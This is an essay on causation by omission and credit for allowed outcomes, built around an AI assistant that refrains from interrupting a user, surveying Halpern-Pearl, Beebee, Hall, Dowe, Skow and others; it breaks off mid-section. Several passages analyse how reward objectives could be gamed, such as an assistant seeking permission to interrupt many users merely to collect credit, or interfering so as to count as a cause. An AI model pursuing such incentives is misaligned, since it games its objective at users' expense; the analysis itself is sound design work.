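# Causation by omission and credit for outcomes an agent merely allowed

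## The question and a running example

Causation by omission occurs when something that did not happen causes an outcome. The standard example is a gardener who does not water the plants, which then die. Most people would call the gardener's neglect a cause of the death, but philosophers dispute whether that can be literally true. Good outcomes raise the same question. A parent lets a child finish a jigsaw without helping, and the child is delighted. Whether the parent caused the delight or only allowed it matters when someone wants to assign credit for it.

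An AI assistant can be in the parent's position. A user is writing a report while an assistant runs alongside, able to interrupt with suggestions at any time. The work goes well, the assistant does not interrupt, and the user finishes satisfied. Did the assistant cause the user's satisfaction?

Assistants that face this choice already exist. In *ProACT*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that follows a group's conversation and at each turn either speaks or stays silent. Silence is the right answer in 1,622 of their 3,244 test cases, but they balanced the set on purpose, so this split doesn't show how often an assistant should stay silent. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), a study of PEARL, a game-support assistant that commented on players' moves unasked, four of ten participants named the interruptions as a drawback. Several of them liked the same kind of help when they had sought it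 out.

### The model

Three variables describe the afternoon. G is 1 if the user's work goes well and 0 if it does not. I is 1 if the assistant interferes and 0 if it does not. S is 1 if the user ends up satisfied and 0 otherwise. One equation connects them:

S = G × (1 − I)

The product is 1 only when G is 1 and I is 0, so satisfaction requires both good work and an assistant that leaves it alone. This is a small structural-equation model, a set of variables with equations that show how they depend on one another. Circumstances outside the model, such as the difficulty of the report and the assistant's settings, determine G and I.

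Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, compare the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side sets the value of the left, but not the reverse. If a friend phones with good news that cheers the user up, S becomes 1, but the report does not improve.

What the equation is good for is working out what would have happened otherwise. To do that, the modeller carries out an intervention, which means fixing one variable at a chosen value, whatever would normally have determined it, and leaving the rest of the model as it was. On the actual afternoon G = 1 and I = 0, so S = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. Set I to 1 and keep G where it was, and S = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. Set G to 0 instead, with I back at 0, and S = 0 × (1 − 0) = 0. The same arithmetic covers every other afternoon the model allows:

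| G | I | S | S if only G changes | S if only I changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Intervening on I is different from learning that I was 1. Suppose the assistant tends to break in when the work is going badly. Someone who learned that it had broken in would then suspect a problem with the report, and might conclude that this problem made the user unhappy. An intervention rules out this reasoning because G stays at 1 while I changes. The philosopher David Lewis excluded the same kind of reasoning, which he called backtracking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that his counterfactuals typically hold the past fixed until about the moment of the supposed change.

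The assistant equation means only that interrupting this user on this afternoon would have spoiled things. Halpern and Hitchcock use a similar equation for a forest fire, and they mean only that a dropped match would have started a fire in that day's conditions. As a law about users in general, the assistant equation would be far too strong, since six of the ten PEARL players did not single out the interruptions at all.

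*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2011) argues that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once a modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct. A modeller who wrote S = G would have no variable for interference, so nobody could credit the assistant with anything within that model. Adding I makes it possible to ask what part the assistant played.

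### From dependence to actual causation

An outcome counterfactually depends on a candidate cause if the outcome would not have occurred without that cause. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The first row of the table shows that both the good work and the assistant's non-interference pass the test, because the user would not have been satisfied if either had been missing.

Lewis required that the two things be distinct, meaning that neither is part of the other or implies the other. If "satisfied" simply meant "worked without interruption", S would depend on I by definition, and no causal question would arise. S therefore has to stand for something separate, namely the user's contentment with how the work turned out.

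Lewis held that dependence between distinct actual events was enough for causation but not necessary, and he later extended dependence to cover absences. A standard example shows why it is not necessary. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the but-for test, even though she plainly broke the bottle.

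Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, devised a definition to handle such cases, and it remains the most influential formal account according to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026). There are three versions. The simplest comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, and it has three conditions:

- The candidate cause and the outcome both actually occurred.
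- There is some set of other variables (possibly none) such that, with those variables frozen at their actual values, changing the candidate makes the outcome fail.
- The candidate contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

Suzy's throw counts as a cause because the modeller may hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fact held fixed, the bottle would not have broken if Suzy had not thrown.

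The assistant's case is much easier. The first condition holds because I = 0 and S = 1 both occurred. The second holds because changing I to 1 makes S fall to 0, without freezing anything. The third holds because I = 0 is a single item, so nothing can be removed from it. Halpern calls the change that reveals the dependence, together with whatever the modeller froze, a witness. Here the witness is just I = 1. By the same steps, G = 1 is also an actual cause. The pair "G = 1 and I = 0" is not an actual cause, because each half meets the first two conditions by itself and the pair therefore fails the third.

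Halpern proves that any single candidate that passes the but-for test is an actual cause under all three versions of the definition. So anyone who accepts the equation and a Halpern-Pearl definition as it stands has to accept that the assistant's not interfering was an actual cause of the user's satisfaction.

The weight of that result depends on how far one trusts the definition. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of actual causation is the right one, and hopes at most to show that his is useful. Another reason for caution is that the equations don't mark which value of a variable is an event and which is the absence of one. If Q stands for "the assistant stays quiet", so that Q = 1 − I, the equation becomes S = G × Q, which has the same form as the equation for a fire that needs both a lightning strike and a dropped match. The equations therefore treat the assistant's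 silence the same way as the match, and a philosopher who thinks that causing something takes a push or a transfer of energy will reply that this is the mistake.

Actual causation also differs from causation as a general tendency. "Smoking causes lung cancer" describes a tendency, while "thirty years of heavy smoking caused David's cancer" is a claim of actual causation about one man. The PEARL players' complaints bear on a general claim, that interruptions tend to annoy busy people. That could be true even if silence made no difference on this particular afternoon, say because the user had muted all notifications. A company could learn the tendency by comparing thousands of sessions with the assistant switched on and off, but it still would not know which users were satisfied because they were left alone.

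The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes influence from token causation, also called actual causation. Influence is a relation between variables. For example, whether the assistant interferes influences whether the user is satisfied. The equation expresses this relation, and it would still be true on an afternoon when the assistant did interfere. Token causation relates particular things that happened or were the case. This distinction helps locate the dispute, because one can accept that I influences S and still deny that I = 0 caused S = 1.

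### What counts as an omission

In everyday English an omission is usually a lapse. Saying that someone omitted to lock the door suggests that they should have locked it. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, uses the word in what she calls the broadest way, which suits this case. An omission occurs if and only if no event of a certain type occurs during some period, where context settles the type and the period. Here the type is the assistant interrupting the user, and the period is the afternoon's work. The assistant did not interrupt, so the omission occurred. No one was at fault, and the omission does not depend on anyone having expected an interruption.

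The definition also doesn't depend on the assistant's reasons. An assistant that considered a suggestion and withheld it omitted to interfere, and so did one that had crashed at noon. The first also refrained, which requires a choice and the ability to act otherwise. The definition doesn't specify what kind of thing an omission is, either. Some philosophers count omissions as events and others as facts or states of affairs. McGrath sets the matter aside because her question is whether omissions cause anything.

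Such a broad definition counts many omissions as causes. If one of the user's neighbours would have ruined the afternoon by ringing the doorbell, the but-for test makes the neighbour's not ringing it a cause as well.

### Two kinds of objective

Whether the assistant caused the satisfaction may be only a curiosity to a bystander. It matters much more if the assistant has an objective, and how much it matters depends on the objective's wording.

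A state objective requires only that the good state hold, no matter who brought it about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives an example of this form, a coding agent whose reward function scores outcomes, for instance by counting the unit tests that pass. If a colleague fixes the code overnight, the count still goes up. A causal objective also requires that the agent's own conduct be a cause of the good state.

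An assistant with a state objective can decide what to do without a theory of omissions. Let p be the probability that the user's work goes well. The expected value of S is p if the assistant keeps quiet and 0 if it interferes, so it should keep quiet whenever p is above zero. The assistant needs the equation to work out what interference would do. But it doesn't need to know what caused what on any actual afternoon, and its score afterwards is S.

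The equation alone doesn't determine whether the assistant meets a causal objective. That also depends on whether I = 0 counts as a cause of S = 1. If it does, the causal objective succeeds in exactly the situations where the state objective does, because S is 1 only in the first row of the table, and there the satisfaction depends on the assistant's silence. If I = 0 does not count as a cause, the assistant can never succeed in this model, because its only positive act is to interfere, and interfering brings S to 0.

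The two objectives are easy to confuse, because an agent can intend to cause a state without caring whether it is the cause. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test for intending to cause an outcome. The agent intended to cause it if another action would have been just as good, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow, but she would not have wanted to water them if they had been certain to grow anyway. By this test she intended to cause the growth, but she wanted grown plants, which is a state objective. A forecast of rain would not satisfy a gardener with a causal objective, because she wants her own actions to make the plants grow.

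Designers sometimes write causal terms into an agent's objective. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), the objective is the effect of the agent's action along selected causal paths, measured against a baseline action. This measures the size of an effect rather than determining whether the action was an actual cause, but it too depends on the agent's contribution and not just the final state.

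Rules about an agent's own conduct can also stipulate how omissions count. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published an account of the values it wants Claude to hold, including a short list of hard constraints. One forbids serious help to people seeking weapons capable of mass casualties. The constraints restrict what Claude itself actively does and do not give it the goal of preventing such attacks, so Claude can always comply by remaining passive. An instruction to cause good states is not explicitly limited to what the assistant actively does, so an assistant that follows one needs an answer to the question the equation left open. If the user is satisfied and the assistant only stayed out of the way, did the assistant cause the satisfaction, and should it get credit for it?

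## Whether not doing something can be a cause

A causal equation can give an assistant's silence the same role as a dropped match, but philosophers disagree about whether that is right. Some hold that omissions never cause anything, some count them as causes in the full sense, and others give them a lesser status, close to causation but different from it. Halpern and Hitchcock represent these positions as different rankings of what is normal.

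### Causing and explaining

Beebee (2004) defends the strictest view in *Causing and Nothingness*. Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Causation is a relation between events.
2. A failure to do something is not an event.
3. So a failure to do something never causes anything.

Drafting the report that afternoon and rereading it with pleasure at the end were both events, but the assistant's not interrupting the user was not. On Beebee's view, then, the full set of causes of the user's satisfaction does not include the assistant's silence.

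David Lewis thought the view that absences cannot be causes was absurd as soon as it was stated. A person thrown into empty space dies, so he concluded that the void is deadly. Beebee replies that the death has plenty of causes without the void, since the victim's blood boils and the air leaves her lungs. Beebee accepts that the void helps explain the death, because the forces that normally keep a person alive were missing.

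This reply depends on separating causing from causally explaining. Beebee follows Lewis in holding that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, which a speaker can do without naming a cause. "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" is a true explanation, although it doesn't identify the particular shot that caused his death. Her main example of an omission is Flora, who regularly waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour and then stops, so that they die. Beebee counts "Flora's failure to water the orchids caused their death" as false and "the orchids died because Flora didn't water them" as true. A hearer learns from the second sentence that Flora didn't water the orchids and that, if she had, their roots would have taken up water and they would have lived.

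Likewise, Beebee would reject "the assistant's silence caused the satisfaction" but accept "the user was satisfied because the assistant didn't interrupt". Accepting the second claim commits her to very little, since she says it is also true that she attended a seminar because no hungry polar bear attacked her. Whether a true explanation is adequate depends on why someone asked for it. A manager deciding whether to make the assistant more talkative has a reason to hear about its silence, but most other people don't.

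McGrath rejects the first premise. People ordinarily speak of objects, persons and facts as causes, as when they say that Al Gore's failure to concede an election caused needless grief, and she finds no good argument for counting only events as causes. She suggests that the restriction comes partly from picturing causes as things that push. Her counterexample is that turning off the heat caused her house to cool, though it pushed nothing. The dilemma is that either omissions never cause anything or far too many of them do, and she finds the first option unacceptable.

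The heating example is a good objection to the idea that causes work by pushing. It is a weaker objection to Beebee's view, because turning off the heat and the cooling that follows are both events. To count against her view, the example has to rely on the step between them, which is the absence of heating.

Lewis counts the assistant's silence as a cause because the satisfaction depends on it and is distinct from it. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) recalled that he had defended a counterfactual analysis of causation, on and off, since his first philosophy course. To count absences as causes, he had to stop treating causation as always a relation between events. Beebee reports that he instead proposed dependence between propositions, such as "the assistant did not interrupt".

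Lewis's sense of "cause" is broad. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), calls it egalitarian because it makes the oxygen in the air as much a cause of a forest fire as the lightning, even if nobody would mention the oxygen. So even someone who accepts Lewis's view needs a further argument to get from "the silence was a cause" to "the assistant deserves credit".

### Production and dependence

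Hall thinks that the two sides have different relations in mind and that both are causal. One is dependence, the but-for relation between wholly distinct events that Lewis relied on. Hall also applies it to facts, including facts about what did not happen. The other is production, which holds when one event helps to bring about another.

Hall separates dependence from production with an example. Suzy is flying a bomber to a target, and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, so the bombing depends on Billy's shot. But the fight took place hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never knew of it, and Hall argues that Billy's shot lacks three features of production.

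Production is local, meaning that a continuous series of intermediate causes connects a cause to its effect. No such series runs from Billy's gun to the bombs.

Production is also intrinsic, meaning that the character of the process between two events, together with the laws of nature, determines whether one produces the other. Suppose the enemy's base had been planning to call him home. Billy's shot and Suzy's flight could have been the same in every detail, but the bombing would not have depended on the shot.

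Lastly, production is transitive, which means that the causes of a cause are also causes of its effect. The enemy's alarm clock got him up in time for his patrol. Without the alarm, Billy would have had nobody to shoot, and without the shot, there would have been no bombing. If dependence were transitive, the alarm clock would therefore have helped to cause the bombing, which Hall finds absurd.

Hall argues that omissions break the same three principles, as the assistant example shows. The user would type the same words and feel the same pleasure on the original afternoon as on one when they had muted all notifications. But the pleasure depends on the assistant's silence only on the original afternoon, and nothing in the writing itself reveals this difference. Omissions also break locality, since it is unclear where an omission is. Hall, writing at home, wonders whether his failure to be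 in his office is located at home or in the office.

He also offers an analysis of production, with much less confidence than he has in the distinction. It covers only deterministic laws, with no backward causation and no action across gaps in time. It goes in steps:

- A set of events at one moment is minimally sufficient for an outcome if, given the laws, it guarantees the outcome and no smaller part of it would.
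- An outcome has a pure causal history back to some time if there is exactly one such set at every moment in between, and tracing the members of any later set back to an earlier moment yields exactly the earlier set.
- An event is a proximate cause of an outcome if both belong to a structure of events that intrinsically matches a duplicate of the outcome together with its pure causal history, in some possible world with the same laws.
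- An event produces an outcome if a chain of proximate causes leads from one to the other.

Every link in such a chain is an event, so the assistant's restraint produces nothing, although the user's satisfaction depends on it. Hall counts this as causation in the dependence sense. He doesn't have to believe in a negative event, because "the silence caused the satisfaction" then means only that the user would not have been satisfied if the assistant had interrupted.

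A critic could accept all this and still deny that dependence is a kind of causation. Hall concedes that production seems the more central idea. People readily agree that Suzy's rock broke the bottle in the earlier example, but when he informally asked about Billy the escort, opinions varied a good deal. He defends dependence by its role in explanation and, above all, in decisions. Suppose a player wants only for her team to win. Her teammates are certain to win if she sits out and will probably lose if she insists on playing. She should plainly sit out, even though she could help to produce a victory only by playing.

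Hall then supposes that the player cares about having helped to bring about the win. Insisting on playing becomes rational, though selfish. An assistant whose objective is to produce satisfaction resembles this selfish player. If there is some chance that the user will end up satisfied with the assistant's help after it interferes, interfering is its only way to succeed.

Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* (2004), draws a similar distinction but uses the word "cause" for only one side of it. In his theory, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as momentum. A causal interaction occurs where two such paths cross and the objects exchange some of that quantity. For example, a rock thrown at a window passes some of its momentum to the glass. Not throwing the rock creates no physical connection to the window,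 so in this theory it does not cause the window to stay whole.

Dowe defines quasi-causation for cases like this. The omission of A quasi-causes an outcome B if B occurred, A did not, and some x caused B that A would have interacted with to prevent B. In the assistant's case, the user's work going well (x) caused the satisfaction (B), and an interruption (A) would have prevented it by disturbing the work, so the silence quasi-caused the satisfaction. Dowe describes quasi-causation as, in essence, the mere possibility of genuine causation.

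He adds that the difference between causes and quasi-causes matters only in metaphysics, and that the two are equivalent for practical purposes. Quasi-causes can serve as means to an end, raise the chance of an outcome and help to explain it, and arguably they track moral responsibility just as well. An exception would be an objective that rewards an assistant for causing good states, because whether the assistant could meet it by staying silent would depend on whether quasi-causes count as causes.

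Botterill and Lavelle (2013), in *The Absent Relata Problem*, find neither Beebee's account nor Dowe's satisfactory. They recommend starting from contrastive explanations and combining them with a study of the processes that actually produced the outcome. The assistant's silence is a good explanation of why the user was satisfied rather than annoyed, but the process that led to the satisfaction was the user's work.

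### Removing an obstacle

Anyone who denies that absences are causes has to deal with machines that work by removing a block. Schaffer argued this in *Causation by Disconnection* (2000), using the example of a gun. In a cocked gun, a catch called the sear holds back a coiled spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear aside, so the spring uncoils and drives the striker into the bullet casing, and the gunpowder explodes. The trigger only prevents the sear from preventing the spring's release, and doesn't push the spring or the bullet. This makes it a case of double prevention, Hall's term for cases like Billy's shot.

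The argument for absences as causes then runs as follows:

1. Pulling the trigger causes the gun to fire.
2. It does so only by way of an absence, the sear's not blocking the spring.
3. Whatever a cause works through is itself a cause of the effect.
4. So some absences are causes.

Vaassen (2022) points out in *Absence and Abnormality* that rejecting the third premise leaves a gap in the chain from trigger to shot. Rejecting the first sounds worse, but some philosophers come close. Dowe, for example, counts drowning a person by holding her head under water as quasi-causation, because it works by keeping oxygen from her.

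Michael Moore, who writes on causation in law and morality, holds that absences cause nothing and that double prevention is never causation. Schaffer (2012), in *Disconnection and Responsibility*, replies that Moore must then deny that beheading people can cause them to die, since beheading leads to death through an absence of blood flow to the brain. To cover negligence, Moore must also let responsibility rest on either causing or something else. He admits that shooting someone through the heart seems as bad as stabbing them there, and explains this by calling some double preventions "near-causes". Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, objects that Moore cannot define the term.

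Some biological processes work the same way as the gun, by removing something that prevents the effect. A muscle fibre contracts when calcium stops the protein tropomyosin from blocking the contraction. In the bacterium *E. coli*, lactose switches on certain genes by disabling a protein that represses them.

Yet other double preventions hardly look like causation. Skow quotes one that Hall published in 2002, called Newt's failed mission. Billy is now the bomber pilot, and an enemy named Newt is on patrol. Newt's side has spotted Billy and is about to order Newt to shoot him down when Newt's plane malfunctions and explodes. Billy flies on and destroys the target. Newt would have stopped him without the malfunction, but it seems wrong to say that the malfunction caused the explosion at the target.

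Skow solves this by dividing double preventions according to whether the obstacle was already preventing the effect. Pulling the trigger moved a sear that had been holding the spring back. Skow calls this interrupting double prevention and counts it as causation. Newt never held Billy back, because the malfunction stopped Newt first. Skow calls this blocking double prevention and holds that it is not causation.

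The division also gives plausible answers in other cases. If two pillars lean on each other and someone shoves one away, the shove causes the other to fall. If heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning burns it down in June, the rain does not cause the fire.

Skow can also answer Schaffer's argument while accepting that pulling the trigger causes the shot, because he rejects the argument's second premise. The sear was pushing on the spring and then stopped. Stopping is a change, so it is an event, whereas something can fail to push without ever having pushed. On this view, every step from trigger to shot is an event. The chain is also local, since the sear touches the spring. Skow argues that only blocking cases produce absurdities like the alarm clock.

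Skow's case that blocking double prevention is not causation is stronger than his case that interrupting double prevention is. If causation is local or transitive, or excludes omissions, that would count against treating blocking double prevention as causation, and he needs only one of these principles to be true. To show that interrupting double prevention is causation, he relies on examples and on the fact that the usual objections don't apply to it, which he calls indirect evidence. This view also has the awkward consequence that disconnecting a hopelessly ill patient from life support causes the death, although many people regard it as letting the patient die. Skow suggests that such an act may be morally on a par with allowing a death if it only returns the patient to a state in which it would have been permissible to leave them from the start.

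### Where an assistant that holds back belongs

Both halves of Skow's division concern an act that stops a preventer, so an assistant that keeps quiet fits neither. The assistant is itself the would-be preventer, and nobody stops it. It resembles a Newt who stayed on the ground that day, with no malfunction to credit for the outcome. Skow's thesis doesn't settle whether such an omission is a cause. He does draw on the moral principle that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and he remarks that his wording of it is plausible only if standing by while someone drowns does not cause the drowning.

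Small changes in how the assistant works would change the answer. Suppose the assistant drafts a suggestion, but a filter cancels it before it reaches the screen. The cancellation is an event, and it prevents an interruption that would have spoiled the afternoon. This is blocking double prevention, with the filter in place of the malfunction, so Skow would not count the cancellation as a cause of the satisfaction.

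Now suppose that the assistant pesters the user until three o'clock and then stops, and the user finally gets on with the report. The pestering had been holding the work back, so by Skow's reasoning the assistant's stopping is a cause of the progress that followed. An objective that rewarded only causes in this sense would therefore give this assistant credit for stopping, and might give none to an assistant that had never bothered anyone. A designer could fix this along the lines of Skow's answer about life support, by giving no credit for merely returning users to the state in which the assistant should have left them.

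### What the word "produce" leaves out

Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that no current account gives a complete reductive analysis of causation, though some help distinguish several useful concepts. Someone writing an objective has to choose words that pick out the relation they want without waiting for the dispute to end.

If "produce satisfaction" is read in Hall's sense, the assistant gets no credit for restraint. A designer might welcome that, since it seems strange to reward a program for doing nothing. But the same reading denies credit for a good deal of real help. If the assistant cancels an automatic restart that would have wiped out the draft, it acts as Billy the escort did. If it closes a frozen window that had been keeping the user from typing, it does what the trigger does to the sear. Both are cases of double prevention, which Hall classes as dependence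 without production, so neither act produces the satisfaction. Reading "cause" in Skow's sense would restore credit for closing the window but not for cancelling the restart, and withholding that credit is hard to justify to a user who nearly lost an afternoon's work.

On a strict reading of "produce", the user might not get credit for what they write either. Typing requires muscles to contract, which they do by double prevention. If double prevention is never production, the user's decision to write a sentence doesn't produce the sentence. Hardly anyone who asks for an assistant that produces good outcomes can mean the word that strictly.

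The phrase "satisfaction that depends on what the assistant does or doesn't do" covers the cancelled restart, the closed window and the silence. It also covers the silence of an assistant that crashed at noon, if it would otherwise have interrupted. Under a matching phrase about the neighbour, the neighbour would get credit for not ringing the doorbell.

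## Too many omissions: the problem and the replies to it

A test that counts the assistant as a cause of the user being undisturbed has no obvious way to exclude the countless other people and programs that don't disturb the user, such as a neighbour who doesn't ring the doorbell.

### Barry and Carlos

McGrath illustrates the problem with a houseplant. Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and it dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. The plant would have lived if either man had watered it, so its death depends on each omission. Yet on the common-sense view, Barry's omission is a cause of the death and Carlos's is not.

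If common sense is right, something about Barry must make a causal difference. The obvious candidate is his promise, but it is hard to see how a promise could affect what causes a plant to dry up. Without such a difference, either neither omission caused the death, or both did, along with the omissions of everyone else who could have brought water. McGrath finds both options unacceptable, so she calls the problem a dilemma.

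Baltimore (2011), in *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation*, describes the problem as a major criticism of Lewis's theory and credits it to Peter Menzies. According to Weslake, in *Proportionality, Contrast and Explanation*, Menzies calls it the problem of profligate causes, and Carolina Sartorio calls it the Queen of England problem, since the Queen didn't water the plant either. Bernstein, in *Omissions as Possibilities*, uses the term "profligate omissions".

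Good outcomes have just as many surplus causes. Lewis observes that an absence of nerve gas in the air is keeping us all alive. In Beebee's example, Maite has just drunk a coffee in Mexico City. Maite could not have drunk it if Beebee had shot her before she put the kettle on, so by the but-for test Beebee helped to cause the coffee break by not shooting her.

Beebee thinks that common sense favours neither side. Her own view, that no omission is a cause, conflicts with common sense about Barry, and the view that dependence is enough for causation conflicts with it about Carlos. McGrath replies that Beebee has trouble with Carlos too. Beebee says that people call Barry's omission a cause because they confuse causing with explaining. But Carlos's omission explains the plant's death in the same way, by ruling out a watering that would have saved it. If Beebee were right, people would call his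 omission a cause too, and they don't. Beebee can answer that only some true explanations are worth giving, but then she also needs an account of which ones.

### Credit for everyone who held back

In the running example only the assistant could interfere. Suppose instead that n systems could each interrupt the user: the assistant, the email program, the calendar, the phone and so on. I1 is 1 if the first system interferes and 0 if it doesn't, I2 does the same for the second, and a single interruption is enough to spoil the afternoon:

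S = G × (1 − I1) × (1 − I2) × ... × (1 − In)

When the work goes well and nothing interrupts, every factor is 1, so S is 1. Changing any one of the I's to 1 makes its factor 0, and so S becomes 0. Each system's omission therefore passes the but-for test and is an actual cause under the Halpern-Pearl definitions. With forty systems, S has forty-one causes, counting the good work.

One might accept all forty-one as causes and measure how much each matters. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of responsibility for this purpose in *Responsibility and Blame*. Let k be the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the candidate cause. The candidate's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if it is not a cause. The definition builds on an early version of the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation, in which the modeller may change other variables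 as well as hold them at their actual values.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single vote matters until five other people have switched, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the winner gets six votes to five, each vote for the winner is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

Each silent system is like a voter in a 6–5 election. The user's satisfaction depends on each system's silence without any other change, so k is 0 and each system gets 1/(0 + 1) = 1, whether there are two systems or two thousand. If the user were more patient, each system would get less credit, but the problem would remain. Suppose it took three interruptions to spoil the afternoon. Two other systems would have to interrupt before any one system's silence mattered, so each would get 1/3. Three hundred silent systems would then have 100 units of credit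 in total, and installing another would add a third of a unit.

When an afternoon goes well, a system needs only the power to interfere to get this credit. If the user has blocked a program's notifications, nothing the program does affects S, so its degree of responsibility is 0. Once the user allows notifications, its degree of responsibility can be 1 even though it still does nothing. An assistant rewarded by this measure would therefore benefit from getting permission to interrupt as many people as possible and never interrupting them.

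Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of the measure, which they did not design for handing out rewards. They think moral questions require both. They also define a degree of blame, which is the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible beforehand, weighted by how probable the agent thought each one was. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and none of them knows which one has the live bullets, that marksman's degree of responsibility for the death is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

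For a good outcome, the same average gives a kind of expected credit. Suppose the assistant thinks the work has a 70% chance of going well and, independently, that an interruption would have a 50% chance of spoiling it. If the assistant keeps quiet, its expected responsibility for the satisfaction is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Someone like Carlos, who doesn't know the user exists, considers no situation in which his silence matters, so he gets 0, which is an improvement. But a prankster who knows about the user's deadline and has their phone number gets as much credit as a considerate colleague, and forty well-informed programs still get forty separate amounts of credit.

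Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) reviews both measures and a refined definition of cause that accounts for what is normal. Such a definition could shorten the list of causes before anyone measures how much each one matters.

### True but not worth saying

Lewis would accept every omission on the list as a cause. If absences cause anything, he says, they cause far more than we would normally want to mention, and we can have many reasons not to mention something true, such as that it is irrelevant, suggests something false, or is already known to everyone. He likewise counts a person's birth among the causes of their death, though it is too obvious to be worth stating. Jonathan Bennett similarly held that people can properly state a causal truth only when the cause stands out in some way. On this pragmatic reply, Carlos's omission did cause the plant's death, but saying so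 would be odd.

McGrath objects that if someone asked Alice whether Carlos's omission was a cause, she would say no rather than just keep quiet about it. McGrath compares this with a case from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which a person standing in front of a red pillar box in good light wouldn't normally say "that looks red to me", because the remark suggests some doubt. Grice had to explain only why people leave this truth unsaid, whereas Lewis and Bennett have to explain why people assert something false. McGrath admits that people sometimes do this for practical reasons. A professor choosing a restaurant with hungry colleagues might say that there are no Indian restaurants nearby, when there is one that refuses to serve philosophers. She sees no comparable reason for Alice to deny that Carlos was a cause.

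Her other objection is that even if rules of conversation explained why Alice talks as if Carlos's omission were irrelevant, they wouldn't explain why she also believes, wrongly, that it is. A defender might answer that people are often confused about causes, and that many would deny, for example, that Caesar's birth caused his death. But McGrath expects those people to change their minds once someone traces the chain from the birth to the death. Telling Alice that the plant would have lived if Carlos had watered it doesn't change her mind, and only makes the but-for test look unreliable.

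The objection about belief is harder to answer, although it relies on McGrath's prediction of how people would react. Even if Lewis has an answer, the pragmatic reply is of little use to someone writing an objective, because it is a theory of what people say. A program that gives credit for every cause will give it forty times if there are forty causes. The designer could tell the program to credit only causes worth mentioning, but would then have to define "worth mentioning", which is the original problem.

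### Nearby possibilities

Bernstein looks for the difference between omissions in how easily the omitted act could have happened. An airline technician has a snack instead of doing a safety check, and the plane crashes. Barack Obama and Abraham Lincoln didn't do the check either. Very little would have had to change for the technician to do it, but Obama would have had to know about the plane and how to inspect it, and Lincoln would have had to come back to life.

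To make this precise, she uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone and are closer the more they resemble the actual world. In her account, an omission has three parts: an actual event (the technician's snack break), a possible event (the safety check), and a counterpart relation between them, which holds because the break could have been a safety check. An absence qualifies as an omission only if the missing event occurs in a close world and would have stopped the outcome. She gives the example of a real headline reporting that an earthquake had not affected train services. This was worth reporting because the earthquake could easily have stopped the trains, whereas it would have been bizarre to report that it hadn't started a civil war in Manhattan.

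Bernstein calls omissions causally salient rather than causes, because she thinks nothing in a merely possible world can cause anything in the actual one. This makes it easier for her to accept some vagueness. Beebee had already rejected the idea of defining causation by absence in terms of close worlds, partly because she saw no sensible way to say how close is close enough. Bernstein agrees there is no sharp cut-off. She thinks it is unclear whether an aviation enthusiast's failure to do the check counts if he was near the plane and knew how to do it, and that an account should leave such cases unclear.

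Beebee also objects that closeness doesn't match people's judgments. Suppose a man neglects his dog so consistently that he is no more likely than a stranger to take it to the vet. When the dog goes blind from an untreated infection, people still pick out his omission and not the stranger's. Bernstein discusses a case with the opposite structure. One neighbour has promised to water a plant while its owner is away, and a nosy neighbour walks past every day and sees it wilting. Either could easily have watered it, but many people hold only the neighbour who promised responsible. Bernstein accepts that the two possible waterings are equally close and says that the promise adds a separate, moral difference. That is a reasonable view of responsibility, but it means that closeness can't single out Barry if someone else could have watered the plant just as easily.

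Among the silent systems, closeness rules out an assistant on a stranger's phone but keeps every program on the user's own computer. It also ranks those programs strangely. Suppose two assistants estimate how useful an interruption would be and interrupt if the estimate passes 0.5. One estimates 0.49 and the other 0.01. The world in which the first assistant interrupts is closer, so that assistant's silence is more salient, and a designer who rewarded salience would reward it more for nearly interrupting.

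Bernstein's treatment of character suggests a way to avoid this problem. When something is urgent, she considers only what the agent was able to do at that moment and ignores its dispositions, so a technician doesn't escape responsibility by being lazy. By that standard, the two assistants get equal credit. But every other program that was able to interrupt gets the same credit, so credit again depends only on the power to interfere.

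### The Prince of Wales

Sartorio pointed out another set of unwanted causes, which Weslake presents in two versions of one story. The Prince of Wales has promised to water the Queen's plant while she is away. He eats a biscuit instead, the plant dies, and he gets a stomach ache.

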